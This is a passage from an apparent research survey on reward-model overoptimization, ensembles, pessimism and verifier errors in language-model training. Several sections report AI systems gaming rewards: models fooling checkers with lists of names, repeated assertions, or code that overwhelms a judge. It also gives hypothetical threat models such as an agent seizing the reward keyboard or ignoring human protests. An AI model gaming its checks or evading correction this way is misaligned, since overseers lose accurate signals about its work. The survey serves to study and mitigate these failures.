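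A policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The judge was the same AI labeling system that had produced the training preferences, so the figure measures agreement with that system, not with people. WARM delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Merging ten models instead of six delayed it further without raising peak performance. The comparison with ordinary ensembles used only two members because larger ensembles needed too many computing resources.

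WARM merges several reward models into one, so it does not show how much they disagree. If five reward models would score a response 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, the merged model produces a single score that does not reveal the outlier. WARM can therefore replace the mean of an ensemble's scores, but not their minimum or a penalty based on their variance.

In a related approach, *UMM-RM* (2025) expands a reward model into several parallel subnetworks, called experts, trains them, and merges them back into one network. Policies trained with the merged model generally won more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model. But the result depended on the weight given to an expert that is always active. At a weight of 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell, and a weight of 0.9 gave the lowest final gold score.

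### A prior on what the reward model may use

Bayesian reward models treat features or weights as uncertain quantities with a prior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a set of factors. Each factor has a strength in that response and a weight that is the same for all responses, and neither can be negative. The reward is the sum over factors of strength times weight. The priors favor values near zero, and training penalizes departures from the priors, so a factor keeps a substantial weight only if it helps enough to predict people's choices.

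This approach is closer to shrinkage than to pessimism. The model represents uncertainty about both the strengths and the weights, but the reward formula doesn't subtract anything for it. The approach limits overestimation by pulling unhelpful factors toward zero before anyone optimizes the score.

The table shows how often three kinds of reward model picked the preferred response. All three used the same 2-billion-parameter base model and were trained on 40,000 comparisons.

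| Test | Standard | Ensemble | Non-negative Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The gain was much smaller for a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose RewardBench score rose from 93.1 to 93.6. On a test where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 with the standard model to 0.12 with the prior. The prior therefore reduced the bias towards longer responses, which more data of the same kind might have reinforced.

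The evidence that this leads to better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with their reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the first gain comes from a trivia test and a reading test, and without those two it is 0.6 points. For the second model, four of the five alternative methods had higher averages than theirs.

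Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of responses from the first model before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained version in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not how much the Bayesian reward model contributed, because the comparison was with the untrained model.

### When best-of-n gets worse

A developer who uses best-of-n can limit the damage from reward errors without estimating uncertainty at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses, ε, defined as the square root of the average squared error. Best-of-n changes how often each response appears. Let w be a response's new probability divided by its old one. Then

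average error on chosen responses = average of (w × error) ≤ √(average of w²) · ε ≤ √n · ε,

where the last two averages cover ordinary responses. The last step holds because w averages 1 and best-of-n can never multiply a response's probability by more than n.

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss compared with a good policy is at most about

C/n + √n · ε,

ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how rare the good policy's responses are. If that policy always answers correctly and one ordinary response in 20 is correct, C is 20. Drawing more responses makes it likelier that a good one is among them, but also that an overrated one is. For constant C, the best choice of n gives a loss of about ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no n does better. The theoretical optimum is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001.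 Best-of-n can still be close to optimal if no good response is extremely rare and the developer picks n well.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals a chosen number β.
3. Draw responses again and accept each one with probability max(0, score − λ)/(highest possible score − λ). Return the first one accepted.

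Suppose half of a model's responses are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in a thousand is worthless but scores 1. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.401, and the results are:

| Method | Chance of the worthless response | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1% | 0.59 |
| Best of 100 | 10% | 0.54 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.22 |
| Best of 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |
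| InferenceTimePessimism, large n | 0.6% | 0.60 |

The new method makes the worthless response only about six times as likely as before, however many responses the developer draws. In effect, it maximizes the score minus a penalty that grows with the square of w, which is faster than a KL penalty grows. A KL penalty with the same β would give the worthless response about 9% of the time. Best of 10 also does well here, but only because 10 happens to be a good choice. Huang and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to know the right n for a given prompt.

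The method's performance provably never drops below a guaranteed level as n grows, but it can still decline if it starts above that level. The developer also has to choose β.

In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini and n = 8,192, the pessimistic method had its clearest advantage with the weakest reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% with that reward model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better on GSM8K, raising accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, compared with 12.0% and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

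### Penalizing unusual responses

InferenceTimePessimism limits a rare response's chance of being selected, whether or not its high score is deserved. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and give each response its own penalty. They borrow from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward a system for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Their method, called caution, instead penalizes responses that a network predicts badly.

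It uses the reward model's internal activity. Partway through the network, each response produces a vector of numbers, T. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to produce a vector P that matches T, using ordinary responses from the language model to the GSM8K training questions. This requires prompts but no human preferences. The penalized score is

reward − λ · (squared distance between P and T).

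The second network predicts T well for responses like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones.

When the predictor was trained to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. A more powerful predictor matched its target more closely but was slightly worse at flagging unusual responses, because it predicted those well too.

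The main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the open reward model OASST, with up to n = 512 responses per question. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor for either benchmark. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all values of n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Choose by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
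|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still ended 1.5 points below its peak. Choosing the most typical response, with no reward model score (last row), did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is unreliable on harder problems and gives high scores to responses that only look good.

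Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer didn't end in the format the prompt required. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another example, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is also far below what guessing would achieve on that benchmark's many multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the chosen responses often contained no answer the grader could read.

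The penalty measures how unusual a response is for the language model, which is only indirectly related to how wrong the reward model's score is. A common mistake that the reward model overrates therefore gets almost no penalty, while a correct solution by a method the language model rarely uses may get a large one.

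## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

An ensemble can cancel or flag an error only if some of its members don't make it. The five reward models that Coste and colleagues combined shared a pretrained network and training data, so they could easily have made the same errors.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and co-authors tested whether ensembles work better when their members have less in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch on the same collection of web text, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which texts each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds to get 25 reward models. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing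 news stories accurately.

The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data. The largest ones picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared when a model chose among many responses. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave the winner 89% of that gain, and models with different pretraining gave it 76%. Checking a model's scores against those of another model with the same pretraining therefore misses part of the overstatement.

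The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the original policy. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models with 3 billion parameters each.

| Chooser | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

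On summaries, giving the members different pretraining more than doubled the benefit of using an ensemble. The rule for combining their scores mattered less. With different pretraining, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation all did slightly worse than the plain mean, by at most 1.7 points.

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty on the summary task from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from the larger model used for evaluation. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 for ensembles with the same pretraining, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for ensembles with different pretraining. With larger reward models, ensembles with different pretraining showed no such fall. But the evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles,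 so it may have shared some of their errors. The judgments of PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, also favored the ensembles' results but showed more overoptimization.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and co-authors also looked at what the policies had learned to write. They found five exploits that even ensembles with different pretraining did not stop:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists. In the preference data, the share was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
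- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer to get wrong.

Raters slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more, and training turned these preferences into large changes. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

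Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose preferred summaries are typically 20 characters longer than rejected ones, and five reward models learn to add between 0.90 and 1.10 points per 100 characters. On the training data, length changes the score by about 0.2, and the five scores are nearly the same. For a summary that is 1,000 characters longer, all five models extend the trend past the point where it holds and add between 9 and 11 points, although a rater might hate the summary. The standard deviation of the five scores is only 0.7, and the minimum rule still adds 9 points. A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, but with λ = 0.5, padding would keep raising the penalized score until the summary was 20,000 characters too long.

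Reward models pretrained with different seeds start from different weights and train on different samples of text, but they share the same kind of network, source of texts and rater preferences. Any of these can lead all the models to extrapolate the same trend.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose each of J scorers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of two scorers have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is 1/J² times the sum of J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Afrin and Shihab write the result as

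v = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and the second approaches ρ. Dividing σ² by v gives the ensemble's effective size, the number of independent scorers whose average would be equally accurate:

effective size = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between any two scorers' errors is ρ = 0.5, five scorers are worth 1.67 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

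To connect this with search, Afrin and Shihab bound the overstatement when a developer picks the best of n responses by average score. They assume that the average's error, z, has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive number t, exp(t · largest z) is at most the sum of exp(t·z) over all n responses, and each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

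expected largest error ≤ ln(n)/t + t·v/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2·ln(n)/v), so

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v·ln n).

An offset that is the same for every response to a prompt adds to the overstatement but doesn't affect the choice.

The bound stays the same if v halves while ln n doubles, which means squaring n. An ensemble with half the error variance of a single scorer therefore reaches the single scorer's overstatement at 1,000 responses only when it searches 1,000,000. With ρ = 0.5, that is the most any ensemble can achieve:

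| Scorers, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size | Responses at which the bound equals that of one scorer with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1.90 | about 520,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1,000,000 |

Five scorers with independent errors would have raised the figure to 10¹⁵. The bound also slightly overstates the benefit of large ensembles. If the errors are exactly normal and all the responses are equally good, an unlimited ensemble reaches the single scorer's overstatement at about 250,000 responses.

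### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Now split each scorer's error into a shared part c, which is the same for all scorers, and a separate part u, which is independent for each one. Afrin and Shihab show that

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores. The shared part is missing from the second formula because it moves all the scores together. Two ensembles of five show what this can lead to:

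| | Mostly shared errors | Mostly separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Var(u) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the average's error | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The ensemble on the left has a tenth of the disagreement, but its average has more than three times the error variance.

No statistic calculated from an ensemble's scores alone can reveal the errors that all its members share. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and every scorer gives the first a 5 and the second a 3. The responses may be worth 5 and 3, in which case the scorers are right, or they may be worth 3 and 5, in which case every scorer overrates the first by 2 and underrates the second by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case using any function h of the response that averages zero. Adding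 h to the true value and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence about the true values or an assumption about what form the errors take.

The proof applies to shrinkage as much as to penalties. Suppose a developer estimates the noise from the disagreement among five scorers and treats the remaining variation in their average scores as real. If the true values, the shared error and each scorer's separate error all have a variance of 1, the average scores have a variance of 2.2. The developer attributes 0.2 of this to noise and keeps 91% of each average score's distance from the mean. The correct fraction is 45%, and the developer keeps too much because they mistake the shared error for real differences in quality.

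### How much error real scorers share

A year before Eisenstein and co-authors, Gleave and Irving suspected in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) that a shared pretrained network was a problem. They fine-tuned copies of one network on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new final layer and a different random half of the data. They then used the copies' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label, but training on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way gave no better accuracy than training on random ones.

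To find out why, they trained a gold model on the full dataset and measured the ensemble's errors against it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Disagreement therefore explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The true figure may be even lower, because this method missed any error that the ensemble shared with the gold model.

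Afrin and Shihab audited reward models from different families. Four of them, two based on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, had an effective size of about 1.5. Their average overstated the best of 32 responses by 0.80 and 0.69 for two small language models, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single scorer. But the audit measured errors against another reward model, and noise in that reference enters every measured error and looks like shared error. Four scorers with independent errors would appear to have an effective size of only 1.6 if the reference were as noisy as each of them. Afrin and Shihab prove that a noisy reference has this effect, so the figure of 1.5 is weak evidence of real shared error. In a separate check, two possible references had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

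Their other audit avoids this problem by using school math questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 responses to each question, and the audit compared six rules for combining the scores of five judges. The plain mean picked a correct response for 10.0% of the 120 test questions, although 36.7% had at least one correct response. The other rules, which included the minimum, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the judges' correlations, scored between 7.5% and 10.8%. None was distinguishable from the mean, but the best and worst rules were only four questions apart. Only about 3% of the language model's responses were correct, so the test could easily have missed a useful difference.

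The evidence for shared errors is stronger when the reference answers come from people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could raise that number to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

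When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Many of the items were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel's effective size was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, the effective size was 2.0, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%.

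Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried to improve on the majority vote by estimating each judge's reliability. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights.

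Using more accurate judges in an ensemble may make shared errors a bigger problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones have more correlated errors. Some of the overlap is unexplained. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

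### Training against a panel

These correlations come from fixed sets of questions. Training pushes a policy toward responses that raise the panel's score, and this may expose shared errors that were rare or absent in the original responses.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K's math problems. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases that merely declared the answer the only logical conclusion or repeated it over and over.

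Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Averaging log-probabilities is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average reward is −1.23, much worse than the −0.51 from four evaluators at 0.6. One very low probability should therefore have been enough to make an exploit unattractive, but they report that the model found templates that scored well with most of the evaluators.

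Other evidence suggests that optimization finds errors that judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), self-play training raised the share of GSM K answers that a judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. After training, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the answer before training.

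These increases vary in size, so the errors are not completely shared. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small model on GSM8K against one judge at a time and measured the share of wrong answers each judge came to accept. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 89%. Larger judges were also harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family. As in Kohli's tests, a developer may gain more by finding the best judge than by adding weaker ones to it, but needs correct answers to know which judge is best.

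Judges can also share a tendency to underrate good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. At their default settings, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. This is a form of pessimism, because the judges then accept an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct is very high.

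The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges therefore did not prevent these errors, and it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 such answers in the training data. The two models trained with this vote as the reward then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, on questions they had never trained on. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, they refused 0% and 2%.

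The experiments suggest why shared errors do more damage in training than separate ones. If a judge wrongly accepts a single answer, the model memorizes it for that question, and the mistake hardly affects new questions. If the judge tends to reject correct answers in a whole category, the model learns to avoid the category, and often goes further than the judge. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of one model's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training, that model refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The overall refusal rate didn't reveal this, because it was about the same as in models whose rewards were based on the correct answers, with extra rejections added at random.

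## What happens when the uncertainty estimate is itself optimized against

A policy trained against an ensemble of reward models can find answers that every model overrates, and the models' agreement makes those answers look safe. In the Arbital article on Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky argues that something similar can happen to any safeguard that relies on an AI system's own uncertainty.

### Uncertainty as a stand-in for error

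In this argument, V is again what people really value, T is the formal target that designers specify, and U is the system's current estimate of T.

A system that maximizes expected value will keep maximizing the proxy U even when it accounts for the possibility that U is wrong, as long as the possible errors are symmetric. Suppose an option scores 10 and the system assigns equal probability to true values of 5 and 15. The expected value is still 10 because the possible errors cancel out. *All I know is Goodhart* makes this point about any symmetric uncertainty.

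The proposal that Yudkowsky examines therefore adds risk aversion. The system avoids options when it is unsure how T rates them, much as a pessimist ranks options by a lower bound. But the designers want it to avoid options where U exceeds V, and the system can only estimate how far U may be from T. A wide search will favor options for which this substitute fails:

- The system may have underestimated its uncertainty about T.
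- The system may know T precisely, while T itself rates the option far above its true value.

### How learning can remove the protection

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a system whose designers define human values in terms of human brains and get the definition wrong. At first the system has little information about brains, so it is unsure about T and treats human behavior as evidence, including warnings that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and calculates that giving everyone heroin is the best outcome under the definition. People shout at it to stop, but it already has all the information the definition requires, so the shouting doesn't change its estimate.

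The same thing can happen with an ordinary penalty. Suppose a harmless option is worth 6, and the system's estimate of it is exact. A harmful option is worth −5, but its value under the faulty target T is 9. After n observations, the system's estimate of that faulty value has a standard error of 10/√n, and the system subtracts two standard errors. If the estimate stays near 9, the harmful option scores 2.7 after 10 observations and just under 6 after 44. At 45 observations its score exceeds 6, and the system chooses the harmful option because its estimate of T has become more accurate.

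### The price of enough caution

Designers might respond by choosing a target that the system can never be certain about. But if no evidence can settle what the target is, human protests can't either, so the system again has no reason to heed them.

The programmers could instead make the penalty so large that it always covers the gap between U and V. Yudkowsky worries that such a system would never act. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the best action has an estimated value of 6, a penalty of 7 on every action makes them all worse than doing nothing. With a somewhat smaller penalty, the system might be so hard to use that they switch the penalty off in cases that seem safe. The search would then exploit any flaw in their definition of a safe case.

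The article acknowledges that the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse are not worked out. Its one hint is that the relation between proxy and goal can be lopsided. A world optimized for happiness would still contain more smiles than usual, even if optimizing for smiles would not produce happiness. The later results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang cover particular distributions, not AI systems in general. The argument therefore identifies one way penalties can fail but does not show that every penalty will.

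### When a penalty can be valid everywhere

The argument does not apply to a penalty that is at least as large as the overestimate for every option. With such a penalty, the chosen option is worth at least its penalized score, no matter how many options are searched. The dispute is about when such a penalty is available.

A fixed deduction can prevent overestimation when the only errors are random and their size is known. With normal noise, deducting about 5.3 standard errors is enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that none of a million options scores above its true value. (The simple formula for many arms is more cautious and gives 5.9.) Afrin and Shihab proved that their bound on the overstatement still holds for a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if, given everything the search has seen, the errors still average zero and their tails are no heavier than before. Training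 can easily violate these conditions. If answers that end with "this is clearly correct" score too high, the policy will write more of them, and anyone who knows the history can predict that the next error will be positive.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent whose caution survives learning. It has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent does the following:

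1. Update its beliefs about a set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards.
2. Keep the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. This reward is the pessimistic value.
4. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculate what the mentor would earn. If that exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, follow the policy from the previous operation.

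Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, imagine a "trap" model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is the prior probability of the trap model, then

probability that the agent ever causes the event first ≤ (1 − β)/w.

An event that occurs when the mentor chooses the action doesn't count.

The proof relies on the trap model and the true model making identical predictions until the event happens. No observation before then can make the trap model less probable relative to the true one. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so with β close enough to 1, the agent very probably keeps the trap model. If it does, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

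This answers the brain-scan example in principle, because the agent remains uncertain about unprecedented events however much experience it gains. It also offers a solution to the over-caution dilemma, since an agent that finds no acceptable action asks the mentor for help. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

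The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in 100,000 and the designers accept a 1% risk, β must be 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because it raises the probabilities of both the true model and the trap model.

The assumptions are also demanding. The agent's set of models must include the real world, and a program of limited complexity must be able to recognize the event. Designers must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. The performance results apply only in the long run, and in general nobody could compute what the agent should do. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the protection.

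Even the ideal agent's guarantee covers only who takes the final step. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing for bias will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are not fair coin flips, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. This is compatible with the theorem because the choice that finally convinces the observer may be the mentor's. For the same reason, the guarantee could fail to prevent a catastrophe that builds up gradually.

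The agent also pursues reward, which is not the same as V. If an operator types in the reward, the agent might get more of it by seizing the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism would discourage this if the agent also kept a model in which reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, because seizing the keyboard would yield little reward in that model. They describe this argument as informal and inconclusive.

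### Checkers that report no uncertainty

Many developers now train language models on math and programming tasks with automated checkers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. It returns the same result every time, so a penalty based on disagreement between repeated checks would always be zero, even when the checker accepts a wrong answer.

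In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so it accepts a list of the eastbound trains' names, which explains nothing. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, because a real rule still works with new names but a list of the old ones fails.

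Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, took the shortcut of giving a list instead of a rule, while the other models Helff and colleagues tested never did. The shortcut was more common on harder problems, with 40 cases in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers hid the list inside what looked like a rule. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two identical models with different checkers. The gap between apparent and real success grew with the simple checker but stayed near zero with the one that renamed the objects. These results come from one kind of puzzle, but they show that a better target can remove an exploit that no measure of uncertainty would have flagged.

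*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that a developer cannot, in general, detect such exploits from the training record alone. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, just as an ensemble's scores look the same with or without a shared error. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it uses only the policy and adds no information about which answers are correct.

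They also worked out when the reward can rise while quality falls. If the checker accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), assuming that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 50% to 70%, the reward rises but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 24%. In their simulations, the effect of training depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, training improved correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

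Moya and colleagues tested a language model on a task that involves replacing digits in a sequence. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained a small model on a mixture of answers, 30% of which copied the hint. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

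They then audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to make the wrong ones less likely, adjusting each update to avoid slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The partial audit probably worked so well because every exploit took the same form. Their theorem assumes that audits cover all the exploits the policy produces, which would be much harder if there were many rare ones.

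Researchers disagree about how often checker errors do real harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes some studies in which training withstood error rates of up to 20% and others in which training amplified exploits. Its own experiments suggest that the results differ partly because exploitation increases when the same shortcut works on more prompts. Training a separate copy of the model for each prompt removed the effect. A shortcut that is rewarded on every prompt is easier for a policy to learn as a general strategy than a set of isolated mistakes.

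Developers can sometimes fix an exploit once they notice it. During training with the checker from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model that judged part of each answer, so the judge accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped the exploit, but someone had to look at the outputs first, because the reward alone would have looked like progress.

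### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

When optimization leads a policy away from the responses that raters have seen, developers can collect new preferences on its latest outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

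The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence if the policy restarted from the original model each round. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

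Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked best. That method also used the most data, so its advantage doesn't prove that fresh labels are especially valuable. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 prompts did much better than those from the first round without using more data. This suggests that it matters which responses the labels cover.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective. With the smaller models, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. Larger reward models benefited more, and by the fourth round, taking the average or minimum of their scores worked almost as well as pooling all the data.

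Wolf and colleagues also found that policies have trouble recovering from overoptimization. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the newer reward models. Restarting from the original model was more reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned and limited how far optimization could go.

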